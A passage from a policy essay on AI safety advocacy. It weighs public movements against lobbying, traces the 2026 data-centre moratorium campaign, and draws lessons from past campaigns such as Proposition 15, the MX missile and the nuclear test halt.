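The protests grew in 2026 and seem to have stayed mostly peaceful. In July, hundreds of people marched between the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). Four days after the students' occupation in Washington, demonstrators dressed as rogue AI agents took balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office near Seattle and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI" (Bishop, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*, 2026). In October, a nationwide protest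 called for both a freeze on rapid AI development and new rules from Congress (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026).

There is no sign yet that any of this helped or hurt a particular bill. The FRONTIER Act neither gained nor lost a sponsor that summer.

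## Broad movements and narrow bills

To worry sixty senators, a campaign needs far more supporters than the hundreds who marched in San Francisco in July, and the quickest way to find them is to recruit people who already have other complaints.

A campaign to license DNA printers might begin with biologists and worried parents. But most people near the planned factory are more concerned about the chemicals it would put in the river, so the next leaflet mentions the river. A union joins because the machines will replace laboratory technicians. The licence stays on the list of demands, but within a year the crowd is chanting "No factory", and most of the volunteers have joined for reasons other than licensing.

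A senator can now satisfy the people who filled her office without supporting the lobbyists' licensing bill. She can support a bill that keeps factories away from rivers, and the company will make the same machines in another state. If she passes the licensing bill instead, those people won't thank her, because the factory is still coming.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht's argument against building an AI safety movement starts from how fast the technology changes. Nobody yet knows which rules would reduce the danger most, and the answer depends partly on how good Chinese models are and how companies divide computing power between training and running models. He thinks that if a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, or around limits on models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, its demand would be unworkable by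 now.

A lobbyist can drop one threshold and propose another the following week, but volunteers who have collected signatures for the first may feel betrayed. Leicht expects splits and infighting when leaders try to change course. He cites the Brexit campaign, which he says united people with very different motives behind one policy but could not transfer their support to another. The example is weaker than he suggests, because Nigel Farage later drew many of the same voters to a new party that campaigned mainly on immigration.

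His comparison with road safety is better. Campaigners there can count deaths, so their supporters can see why they moved on from seat belts to car design and then speed limits. But a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe would be invisible. Some apparent victories might even make things worse, for example if a company stopped releasing its most advanced models but kept using them internally.

The measures safety lobbyists have a chance of winning, such as whistleblower protections, are too modest to bring out a crowd. Leicht therefore expects organisers to draw on anger about jobs, inequality and the environment, and those causes to take over the movement. Politicians could then respond to the demand for AI regulation with laws that do little about catastrophic risk.

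Leicht worries about sponsored activism because politicians care about a few thousand callers mainly as a sign of what other voters think, and callers recruited by donors are a poor sign of that. He would rather have several groups that each speak for a narrow constituency, as Encode does for young people.

### The case for going public

Holly Elmore of PauseAI made her case for public advocacy in 2023 and anticipated some of the objections in Leicht's later essay. In her view, campaigners can tell legislators what the public wants a law to achieve and leave the text to specialists and committees. She chose "Pause AI" because it is hard to misread, whereas many conflicting policies could count as regulating AI. She wanted a global halt on developing the most advanced models until the companies proved it was safe to continue, a demand that would still apply after someone trained a bigger model.

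This answers Leicht's point about thresholds only until somebody has to write the bill. Legislators would then have to decide which models to stop and what proof would end the halt, and people who agree on the word "pause" may disagree about both. Supporters of the nuclear freeze had the same trouble once Congress began amending their resolution.

Elmore also argued that public pressure would strengthen the insiders, since a company facing an angry public has more reason to let outside researchers test its models. If safety advocates kept quiet, she thought, the companies would explain AI to the public instead. She worried most that one party might adopt the slogan. She imagined Donald Trump calling for a pause and his opponents immediately turning against the idea. To reduce this risk, she proposed a politically broad coalition, though she did not think anyone could rule it out.

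Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a more defensive argument for a broad base. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked the danger that AI could wipe out humanity last among its concerns about AI. Job loss, cyberattacks and surveillance ranked much higher. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whoever organises will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, said "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination", and wants to recruit worried parents and people who live near data centres.

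Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Leicht thinks public support for AI rules already influences politicians, while McCoy thinks politicians will ignore people who are not organised. Sherman expects people who join a movement because of their electricity bills to start worrying about extinction too, while Leicht expects people with concerns like theirs to outnumber those worried about extinction.

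Elmore also wants the pause itself, while Leicht wants rules that officials can keep adjusting, so they might disagree about whether a movement that won a pause had succeeded or made a mistake. Elmore also felt it was wrong to keep such warnings from the public, whatever the tactical advantages. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains online creators to talk about AI risk, objects to a small group of experts deciding what everyone else should fear. "Like, how do you know how I feel?" he asked. If he is right, a movement's members are entitled to shift its focus from extinction to jobs, and Leicht has no grounds for calling that capture.

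### From Howell Township to the Senate

The campaign against AI data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, has partly tested these predictions. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000), where a developer wanted to build a billion-dollar data centre, reportedly for Meta. According to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, more than a hundred people spoke against the project, and the meeting lasted past two in the morning. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. In November the township halted data centre development for six months, and the developer later withdrew.

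The environmental group Food and Water Watch called for a national halt that October. Its policy director, Mitch Jones, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people mostly dismissed the idea "out of hand". In December it organised a letter to Congress from more than 230 progressive groups. WIRED (2026) quotes their warning that data centres threatened Americans' "economic, environmental, climate and water security".

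Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont endorsed the halt eight days after the letter but gave different reasons for it. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reports that he talked about AI's effects on employment and on children's development. When Denver announced its own halt in February, Sanders wrote in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that he agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity costs, but that these were not the only concerns.

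On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a federal bill. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". A politician had added AI safety to a popular environmental campaign. In less than six months, the campaign's stated concern had moved from water to human survival, the opposite of the drift Leicht predicted.

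### What would end the national halt

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions. Those laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, so that they did not threaten people's health, civil rights or "the future of humanity". They would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws.

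People worried about their power bills would get what they wanted. Those worried about land would get a veto, because affected communities could reject a project. Water, the main complaint in Howell, is named only in the list of things the Energy Department would have to report every quarter, although a general condition against harming the environment could cover it.

The safety condition is much vaguer than the audits in the FRONTIER Act, which came four months later. It names no agency and no test, and it applies only when a company releases a product. A company could keep training models in its existing data centres during the halt and use them internally without any review.

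The bill also could not bind a later Congress to the list. A new majority could protect households from higher utility bills, repeal the halt and postpone the review of AI products. That would satisfy many of the people who had campaigned against data centres, and the safety advocates would lose their leverage.

WIRED considered the bill highly unlikely to pass, so the bill's main effect so far has been on the coalition. At a protest in San Francisco four days before the announcement, Michaël Trazzi and other AI safety activists were excited that "we have Bernie on our side". But in a North Carolina primary that month, Sanders endorsed a challenger to Representative Valerie Foushee, while a super PAC led by Brad Carson, who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported her. Foushee narrowly won. Understanding AI quotes the labour writer Brian Merchant as saying that Sanders's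 talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

Nat Purser, a technology policy advocate who shares many of Sanders's worries about AI, called the bill "a progressive policy grab bag" in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. She argued that combining so many aims made each less likely to be achieved, and that the bill could make AI safety look like a left-wing issue when it needed support from both parties. A reader replied that the bundle was useful for building a coalition, because people worried about jobs or the environment might listen to warnings about AI from someone who took their concerns seriously.

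Masley, who writes about AI's environmental effects and is worried about advanced AI, thinks most local halts only move data centres elsewhere. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centres elsewhere. Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knew of no halt that had stopped one of those sites.

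Masley also fears that voters will see a halt as the tough position on AI. A politician who has supported one will seem to have acted on AI already, so a later bill on the models themselves may look unnecessary. He thinks a national halt with strict export controls might be good policy, though. Sanders proposed something close to this, so Masley's criticism applies mainly to state and local halts, which are also the ones that pass.

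He also objects to recruiting people with claims about water that he considers false. Understanding AI agrees that data centres use little water compared with farms and factories, though they use a lot of electricity. If safety groups repeat the water claims, they damage the expert credibility that Leicht wants to protect, but if they correct those claims, they contradict most of the people who spoke in Howell.

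### Halts that leave out AI safety

States and towns have taken up the halt without Sanders's conditions on AI. Maine's legislature passed one in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to Casper's *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (2026). New York's legislature followed in June with a one-year halt on permits for data centres above 20 megawatts. The bill also required environmental assessments, separate electricity and water rates, and labour protections, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

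Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign that bill but issued an executive order on 14 July that halted construction of data centers of 50 megawatts or more for one year (Washington Examiner, *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*, 2026). It was the first statewide halt in the country. At the signing she said progress should not bring higher utility bills or noise (King, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). Her staff said an order was the fastest way to act while she negotiated over the rest (Axios, *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026). In early December the legislature's bill was on its way to her desk, and legislators complained that the order fell short (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

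Seven months before the order, Hochul had signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to weaken it. So she was tougher on the buildings than on the models, as Masley's argument would predict. But she made the two decisions under different pressures, and nobody has shown that the halt hurt the safety lobbyists. The reverse happened in Congress, where the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act kept the audits that safety lobbyists wanted and dropped the earlier draft's provisions on workers.

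The halts have spread fastest in towns and counties. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that by early November 2026, a University of Virginia research group had reviewed more than 300 local halts in force across 45 states. The group counted 73 new halts in June but only 28 in September. Most last about a year, and several places adopted one before any developer had applied to build there.

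Voters went further in November, approving 33 of 34 proposed restrictions and rejecting all 13 measures that favoured development. These figures come from Hunter's count, which is more complete than the first reports after the election.

State legislators have also become less welcoming to data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 11 per cent of the bills on data centres in the 2026 sessions offered new or larger incentives to build them, down from 32 per cent in Bernard's survey a year earlier. But *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that governors and state legislators were hesitant to copy New York's halt.

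### What the opponents are worried about

Yglesias argues in *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real* (2026) that opponents of data centres are worried about local effects, not AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats the same fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effects on jobs and daily life.

Most of the evidence supports Yglesias. Where residents' complaints prompted a local halt, the recorded reasons are mostly utility rates, water and higher costs. These records probably understate worries about AI, because a planning board can refuse a building for its noise but not for its effect on the labour market. But pollsters don't have that limitation, and Masley points to a survey by the news site Heatmap that let people explain in their own words why they opposed data centres. Very few gave a reason related to AI safety.

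People who oppose data centres may still worry about AI when asked about it directly. But the campaign gives little support to Sherman's hope that local complaints will lead people to worry about extinction risk. So far a few national politicians have linked the two, but the councils passing the halts have not.

Other campaigners want to take the opposition in a different direction. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier urges organisers to campaign against corporate wealth and power and to avoid "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence". Leicht warned about this kind of takeover, but safety advocates have little reason to complain, since other people built the movement.

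### The charge of manufactured support

The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to warn the public about AI as propaganda funded by "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer. The campaign against data centres has faced a similar charge. In *Follow the Money*, the partisan newsletter amuse counted 107 days between the December letter and the federal bill, and suggested that this was too efficient to be spontaneous.

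Sanders's bill followed organized lobbying. WIRED reports that Food & Water Watch advised his office and helped write New York's bill. When the New York bill passed, Food & Water Watch's *Gov. Hochul Must Sign One-Year AI/Crypto Data Center Moratorium Passed by Legislature* (2026) urged Hochul to "listen to public opinion rather than corporate lobbyists", but did not describe the group itself as a lobbyist. Still, Sanders already agreed with the people lobbying him, so 107 days is not suspiciously fast.

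The local opposition, by contrast, appears to be genuine. Howell's residents filled their meeting before Food and Water Watch had called for a national halt. By 2026 there were 833 organised groups in 49 states, according to an analysis cited by Platformer, and it would be very hard for one organisation in Washington to invent them. The ballot results are better evidence, because donors can pay for advertisements and phone calls, but voters had no reason to vote as they were told.

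Leicht's warning remains more relevant to AI safety itself. AI safety organisations depend on a few funders, and they can't cite a state vote on frontier AI audits as evidence of independent support, because no state has held one.

### When a movement belongs to one party

Politicians from both parties have criticised data centres. WIRED names several prominent Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley, who criticised them before Sanders did, and Republicans introduced Oklahoma's proposal for a halt. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026) reported that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Trump ally, called for strict regulation in 2026. But Democrats are more likely to view data centres negatively, two of the best-known progressives in Congress wrote the federal bill, and in August Trump said that communities opposing data centres would end up "backwards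 and poor".

If the cause becomes a Democratic one, it will have trouble getting sixty votes in the Senate. It may also lose volunteers when Democrats win. The political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas studied this in the American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Between January 2007 and December 2009 they surveyed 5,398 demonstrators at 27 protests, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco. To avoid approaching only people who looked friendly, surveyors picked one person in the crowd and counted from there to decide whom to ask. The questions covered party loyalty, membership of organisations, past protests and reasons for coming.

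Over those three years the biggest rallies shrank from hundreds of thousands of people to thousands, and then to hundreds. Democrats had taken control of Congress in January 2007, and Barack Obama became president two years later. He kept troops in Iraq and sent tens of thousands more to Afghanistan, so the protesters had not achieved what they marched for. Heaney and Rojas found that Democrats in particular had stopped attending. Many of them had been protesting against a Republican president as much as against his wars. The coalitions that remained were smaller and more radical.

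The researchers surveyed whoever turned up at protests rather than following the same people over time, so they had to infer who had left from changes in the crowd. American deaths in Iraq had also fallen sharply by 2009, and the recession gave people other worries, but neither change easily explains why Democrats left faster than other protesters. Some may simply have trusted Obama to end the wars, though the movement still lost their participation.

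The AI campaign could lose activists who mainly oppose Trump when he leaves office, whether or not Congress has passed a law. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027 with Trump still president, so any large loss of this kind seems more likely after the 2028 election. Opponents of data centres may be harder to demobilise, since a change of president would not lower their electricity bills. Many of the local halts expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027, so organisers will soon find out how many volunteers still come to council meetings.

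## When protest and lobbying help each other

Volunteers who keep coming to council meetings can help a lobbyist, but only if their pressure matters at the stage where her bill is stuck. A march might persuade a committee chair to hold a hearing but fail to win the last three votes on the floor. Since the early 2000s, several sociologists have tested this by studying each stage of lawmaking separately, whereas earlier researchers mostly counted the laws that passed.

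### From hearings to votes

The Equal Rights Amendment would have guaranteed equality of the sexes in the US Constitution. Thirty-eight states had to ratify it between 1972 and 1982, and 35 did. Congress sent every state the same text, which makes it easier to compare how their legislatures responded. Sarah Soule and Brayden King estimated how much women's organisations, public opinion and the political climate in each state affected whether legislators took up the amendment, and whether they then ratified it. The organisations had more effect on whether legislators took it up than on whether they ratified it.

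King, with Cornwall and Dahlin, had already found a similar pattern in state bills on votes for women (*Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time*, 2005). They argue that as a bill advances, the rules get stricter, which uses up a movement's resources, and the consequences become more real, so lukewarm supporters back out. Suffragists could get their bills before a legislature, but their tactics and organisation made less difference once the voting began.

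Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) point out in *Where and How Do Movements Matter?* that Soule and King measured organisations rather than their activities. A state whose organisations wrote letters would look the same in Soule and King's data as one whose organisations marched every week.

Lobbyists may not have done much better than marchers at the final stage. Strickland (2025), in *Who Stopped the Equal Rights Amendment?*, compared lists of registered lobbyists from 374 state legislative sessions with 6,952 votes on the amendment. The number of lobbyists on each side was related to how Republicans voted, but not to how Democrats voted. Insurance companies, which some supporters still blame for the defeat, had no measurable effect on either party. Strickland concludes that lobbying for and against the amendment probably did not decide its fate. In 1973 the main groups had agreed that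 the National Organization for Women would apply outside pressure while the League of Women Voters trained lobbyists, but they coordinated very little afterward, so the amendment is a poor test of what protest and lobbying can achieve together.

Environmental law is a better example. Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule studied congressional hearings and laws on the environment from 1961 to 1990. Protest had no direct effect on whether laws passed. Hearings became more frequent after what the researchers call institutional protest, meaning conventional activities such as lawsuits and press conferences rather than marches and civil disobedience. The Climate Emergency Fund (2026), which pays for climate protest, cites the study as evidence that environmental protests led to more hearings. It omits the word "institutional", an important distinction for activists deciding whether to use civil disobedience.

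Johnson and colleagues studied the same thirty years and found that neither protest nor insider work was by itself linked to the passage of environmental laws, but Congress passed more of them when both were common. This is the most direct statistical evidence that the two routes can help each other. However, it covers only one movement, and Congress passed many of the main pollution laws in the early 1970s, when both parties and most of the public already wanted them. The researchers controlled for public opinion and party control, but they had few years to study in which protest was high and lobbying low, or the reverse.

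One of the three, Jon Agnone, reached a different conclusion in a separate study of federal environmental laws from 1960 to 1998. According to Grist, he found that each protest raised the likelihood of a new law by 1.2 per cent, and that protest mattered more than public opinion or conventional advocacy. Because the two studies share a researcher and a movement but differ so much in their results, the results probably depend heavily on the years chosen and how the model is built.

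McAdam and Su's *The War at Home* compared protests against the Vietnam War reported in the New York Times between 1965 and 1973 with votes in Congress on the war. After protests involving violence or property damage, members were more likely to vote for peace, but they voted on the war less often. After large demonstrations, they voted on it more often but were less likely to vote for peace. Antiwar lobbyists needed Congress to hold a vote and a majority to win it, and neither kind of protest reliably brought both. Some of these patterns may reflect events that influenced both protesters and Congress, such as the invasion of Cambodia in 1970.

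Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, reviewed 45 articles on 54 movements and agreed that protest has the most influence when an issue is getting onto the agenda. All but four of the movements had some measurable effect, though it nearly always depended on other conditions, such as who held power. But researchers had mostly studied the largest movements, which are the most likely to have had an effect.

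According to the review, skill at the early stage may not carry over to later stages. In 1934 the Townsend Plan, a campaign to pay every elderly American $200 a month, quickly gained almost a million members. But it had far fewer people who could deal with Congress, and it could not present coherent testimony there. When it backed a bill with smaller pensions, opponents used the $200 demand to turn the public against it.

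More recent work is less encouraging about protest in general. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) examined 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022 and found that most produced a great deal of internet activity but hardly any change in opinion, voting or legislation. The exception was the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, which increased legislative activity on racial issues. A Brookings analysis of more than 1,700 policing bills suggests that bills then did better in states with strong advocacy organisations, and that reform stalled where people had mobilised only briefly, without such backing.

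Narrower studies find more evidence that protest affects legislation. Sato and Haselswerdt (2022) tracked gun bills week by week in every state from 2017 to 2019, a period that includes the school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Marches for gun control made gun control bills more likely to advance, but did not discourage legislators from loosening gun laws. Legislators may find it easier to act on a march in their own state for a specific kind of bill they are considering than on a national protest.

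Protest generally seems better at getting legislators to consider an issue than at getting a bill passed. A campaign that wants a law therefore needs a way to keep up the pressure until legislators vote. Antinuclear campaigners in California did this even though they lost the public vote they had organised.

### Proposition 15 and the bills that replaced it

In 1976 California had three working nuclear plants and four under construction, and utilities planned another 24, according to *Special Report*, an article written before that year's vote on Proposition 15. Campaigners had proposed this law themselves and collected enough signatures to put it on the 8 June ballot.

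The official summary, *Nuclear Power Plants*, shows how severe the initiative was. Federal law limited what a plant's owners would have to pay after an accident. Unless Washington removed that limit or the owners waived it within a year, nobody could build a new plant, and existing ones could run at no more than 60 per cent of their licensed power. After five years, plants would have to cut their output by 10 per cent a year unless two-thirds of the legislature confirmed that their safety and waste systems worked. Opponents called it the "shutdown initiative", which was reasonable, since a little over a third of legislators could have closed the industry by withholding their votes.

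A State Assembly committee had held long hearings on the measure, and its chairman, Charles Warren, prepared three milder bills. The legislature passed them, and Governor Jerry Brown signed them less than a week before the public vote on the measure. The new laws let existing plants keep running and utilities finish the four under construction. But the state could not approve any more plants until its Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste, the intensely radioactive material left in used fuel. A similar condition applied to reprocessing, which recovers usable material from used fuel rods.

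Proposition 15 then lost by two to one. Pacific Gas and Electric's *California's Proposition 15* attributes the loss to voters finding the measure too drastic and to a campaign that stressed higher costs and lost jobs. The company had good reason to prefer this explanation, but the new laws may also have hurt the measure. Someone mainly worried about waste could now vote no and still expect the state to address it.

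Warren's bills were a compromise, like the House's later freeze resolution, but they had legal force from the start. Nobody could build another plant by promising to solve the waste problem later. In 1978 the Energy Commission found that the conditions had not been met. The same year, San Diego's utility gave up its planned Sundesert plant in the desert after failing to win an exemption. The federal government still has no permanent repository for the waste.

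Pacific Gas and Electric challenged the waste condition, arguing that federal law left nuclear safety to the federal government. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the condition because California had given an economic reason for it. A plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down or face unpredictable costs, and states had always been free to decide whether a power station made economic sense. Federal law would have preempted the condition if the legislature had said it was protecting people from radiation.

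Proposition 15 would have required legislators to judge whether plants were safe, so it would probably have lost in court even if voters had approved it. The insiders' bill may have restricted nuclear power more than the campaign's measure could have. Yet legislators seem very unlikely to have passed the bill that week without the measure on the ballot. The experiments on public opinion found little sign that an extreme demand makes a moderate group more popular, but a legislator with a vote five days away has to consider more than which group she likes.

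It is unclear how many plants the law prevented. Utilities across the United States cancelled nuclear projects in the late 1970s and 1980s because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly, and California's utilities would surely have cancelled many of the 24 as well.

Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout From the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) noted that similar measures were on the November ballot in Oregon and Colorado. Voters rejected those too, but Oregon's campaigners tried again in 1980 and won a law that requires a licensed waste repository and a statewide vote before anyone can build a nuclear plant.

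California's conditions still applied in 2026, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but pressure to relax them was growing. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) attributes the pressure to the state's climate goals and to electricity demand from AI. A bill to exempt small reactors failed in January, according to LegiScan's *CA AB305* (2025). A broader bill would have exempted reactor designs that federal regulators had licensed since 2005. Its opponents included the Sierra Club's California branch and the Union of Concerned Scientists, according to Davis Vanguard (2026). By May, legislators had replaced the proposed exemption with a study, according to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026).

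### From 200 missiles to 50

After the House passed its freeze resolution in 1983 and then approved money for the MX missile, the surviving peace groups had a national network but had achieved very little. *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024) describes how they used that network over the next decade to pursue smaller, binding restrictions. Cortright ran SANE for most of the 1980s and wants activists to recognise partial victories as victories, so his account is good evidence of how the groups worked together but weaker evidence of how much they achieved.

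The original MX plan was for the air force to move 200 missiles around a vast area of Utah and Nevada so that the Soviet Union could not target them all. Ranchers, Native American communities and environmentalists objected, and in May 1981 so did the Mormon Church. This local opposition gave Reagan good reason to abandon the plan, and that October he did so and cut the number of missiles to 100. Reagan made this first halving himself, although Cortright credits it to amendments in Congress.

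The fight then moved to Congress. Lobbyists from the peace and arms control groups met every week as the Monday Lobby Group. They agreed on which amendment to support, then alerted organisers in the districts of the members they needed to persuade. The organisers got constituents to contact those members and local newspapers to cover the issue. Cortright says they could mobilise hundreds or even thousands of registered voters in a district at short notice, which California's freeze campaign had been unable to do. The calls also made members more willing to meet the lobbyists.

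The coalition lost many of the votes, but Congress had to approve money for the missile every year, so another vote always followed. In 1985 a compromise capped deployment at 50 missiles.

Some activists still objected to campaigning against only one weapon. Cortright replies that the MX was expensive, unpopular and already in trouble, and that a winnable fight gave the groups practice for harder ones. The missile's weaknesses also make it harder to credit the campaign with the result. With the desert scheme gone, the air force planned to put the missiles in existing silos, which Soviet warheads could destroy. Some senators, including Sam Nunn, had no objection to the missile itself but did not want to pay for more until someone found a safer place to put them, and the lobbyists probably depended on these senators more than the reverse.

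Cortright also describes the movement after 1983 differently. He accepts that the Freeze Campaign faltered, but says that membership of SANE and the Council for a Livable World peaked in 1986. He makes a similar argument about the movement against the Iraq war, which he thinks shifted from marching to lobbying and elections. In his view, Heaney and Rojas mistook this shift for a collapse. He may be right about many experienced activists, but he has no count of how many people changed their methods and how many stopped, and lobbyists can only call on those who stayed active.

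### How Congress halted nuclear tests

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. In three months, SANE and the Freeze Campaign collected more than a million signatures for a joint halt. A year later the House voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests, and it passed similar measures in 1987 and 1988, but the Senate refused each time.

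Meanwhile, other activists tried to obstruct the tests. Between 1985 and 1988, police arrested more than 13,000 people in protests at the Nevada test site, including Cortright and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Oregon Peaceworks, one of the strongest state groups in the freeze movement, drove much of this protest. It also wanted a sympathetic member of Congress, so it persuaded Mike Kopetski, a Democratic state legislator, to run for the seat around Salem. Kopetski visited the test site with the protesters, lost narrowly in 1988 and won in 1990.

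Kopetski's 1991 bill would have stopped American nuclear tests for a year. He recruited Richard Gephardt, the House Democratic leader, as a cosponsor, while local peace and religious groups pressed their own representatives. After the House passed it, Mark Hatfield of Oregon and George Mitchell, the Democratic leader, took it up in the Senate. To get past a threatened veto, they brought in James Exon, a hawkish Democrat from Nebraska, and changed the text. The new version shortened the halt to nine months and allowed up to fifteen more tests after it. Testing would then end permanently in 1996, unless another country tested after that date. The bill also called for negotiations on a treaty.

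The halt to nuclear testing passed the Senate by 68 votes to 26. Its sponsors attached it to a spending bill that included $500 million for a particle accelerator in Texas, President Bush's home state. Bush opposed the halt but signed the bill on 2 October 1992, a month before the presidential election. Bill Clinton extended the halt the following year and never used the fifteen tests the law allowed. The halt continued even after the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999.

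The choice of Exon fits a wider pattern. In *Friends or Foes?*, Olzak, Soule and colleagues (2014) found that environmental bills were less likely to become law when their sponsors were strong allies of the movement. Successful sponsors had voting records closer to the middle of Congress. A movement that helps elect an ally like Kopetski to introduce a bill may still need a more centrist legislator like Exon to get it passed.

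The activists kept the idea alive through six years of defeats in the Senate, and Cortright calls the law "a testament to activist political clout". But by the time the Senate agreed, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and both Russia and France had suspended their own tests. An equally good campaign had failed under Reagan, so many of the missing votes probably came because the Cold War had ended.

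### A deadline, a bill and people who stay

In each of these cases, legislators had to decide something by a certain date. The California campaigners created their own deadline by getting Proposition 15 onto the ballot. The peace groups used Congress's annual deadlines for approving military and energy spending. Bush could have vetoed a separate bill on testing much more easily than one that also paid for an accelerator in Texas.

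Legislators also had a less drastic bill available. Warren's committee had spent months on its alternative, so nervous legislators did not have to write one in the last week. The Senate sponsors of the test halt could start from a text the House had already passed. Insiders helped the outsiders most by preparing these bills, because the outsiders had created the pressure but could not have written a waste-disposal rule that would survive the Supreme Court.

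Groups that outlasted a defeat were essential to the test halt and useful against the MX. They mattered less to California's law, which passed before the campaign lost its vote. Oregon, however, shows what such groups can do when the first attempt fails. In the test-ban campaign, Oregon Peaceworks kept going from 1988 to 1991, when there was no serious prospect of winning in the Senate, by working to elect a candidate.

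Three successes can only suggest that these conditions help. The MX and test-ban campaigns shared many organisations, so they are not independent cases. A fair test would also need to include campaigns that met the conditions and failed.

One is the Equal Rights Amendment, which had a deadline, a finished text and local groups that kept going for ten years. But its opponents would win if nothing happened before the deadline, whereas California's utilities feared what would happen if legislators missed their deadline. Vermont's food labels add another complication. The date they became compulsory pushed the companies to negotiate, but the bill the companies agreed to cancelled the labels.

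## How coalitions can limit the conflict

The lobbyists who fought the MX missile met every week and agreed on an amendment before anyone alerted organisers in the districts. Most coalitions don't set up a process like this until a bill has divided them, and by then they struggle to agree.

Campaigners have plenty of advice on how to limit this conflict, but researchers have tested little of it. Hahrie Han's work on how groups develop activists is based on systematic comparison, and good theory supports setting limits before a negotiation. The rest of the advice comes mainly from a few cases and the judgement of people who have run campaigns.

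### Separate organisations for lobbying and direct action

A group that both lobbies and blocks roads can expect senators to hold its activists' arrests against its lobbyists. The activists also have to argue with the lobbyists before every protest.

At a meeting in Philadelphia in spring 1957, opponents of nuclear testing tried to avoid this conflict by agreeing to form two organisations instead of one. Liberals who wanted to win over the public and Congress formed SANE. Radical pacifists, led by the Quaker Lawrence Scott, formed what became the Committee for Nonviolent Action. According to a note on civilresistance.info, SANE appealed to the public, lobbied in Washington and backed peace candidates in the 1962 primaries, while groups like the Committee took direct action against tests and bases.

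Police arrested members of the Committee who tried to enter the Nevada test site in August 1957. The next year Albert Bigelow, a former naval officer, set out with a small crew to sail the Golden Rule into the Pacific test zone, but the Coast Guard stopped them off Honolulu. Because SANE was a separate organization, a mother worried about strontium-90 could join it without having to defend these protests, and Bigelow could sail without its permission. By the summer of 1958 SANE had about 130 chapters representing some 25,000 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*.

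SANE's respectability was useful later. Norman Cousins, one of its founders, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, before the 1963 test ban, and then helped to organise the public campaign for the Senate's consent. Kennedy probably would not have given this work to someone the Coast Guard had arrested at sea.

But this is one case, and the treaty had many other causes. The experiments on radical flanks offer some indirect support, because the moderates gained when participants read about two groups with different names and no stated connection.

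The timing of the separation may also matter. British campaigners divided the same work only after they had quarrelled. In 1960 Bertrand Russell, the president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, helped to launch the Committee of 100 to organise mass civil disobedience. He did so without the agreement of the campaign's chairman, and resigned as president during the row that followed. Russell was famous and had led both groups, so the public could hardly see them as unconnected.

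Two organisations also need two offices, and they often ask the same donors to pay for them. Separation does not protect a lobbying group from accusations about its own members. According to its successor, Peace Action, SANE held an overflow rally at Madison Square Garden in May 1960. Shortly before the rally, Senator Thomas Dodd alleged that communists had infiltrated SANE. Cousins forced out the rally's organiser, SANE barred communists, and several chapters and well-known supporters left in protest. EBSCO's *SANE (National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy)* lists these accusations, along with disagreements over Vietnam, among the conflicts that undermined the organisation.

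### Limits on concessions, agreed before talks begin

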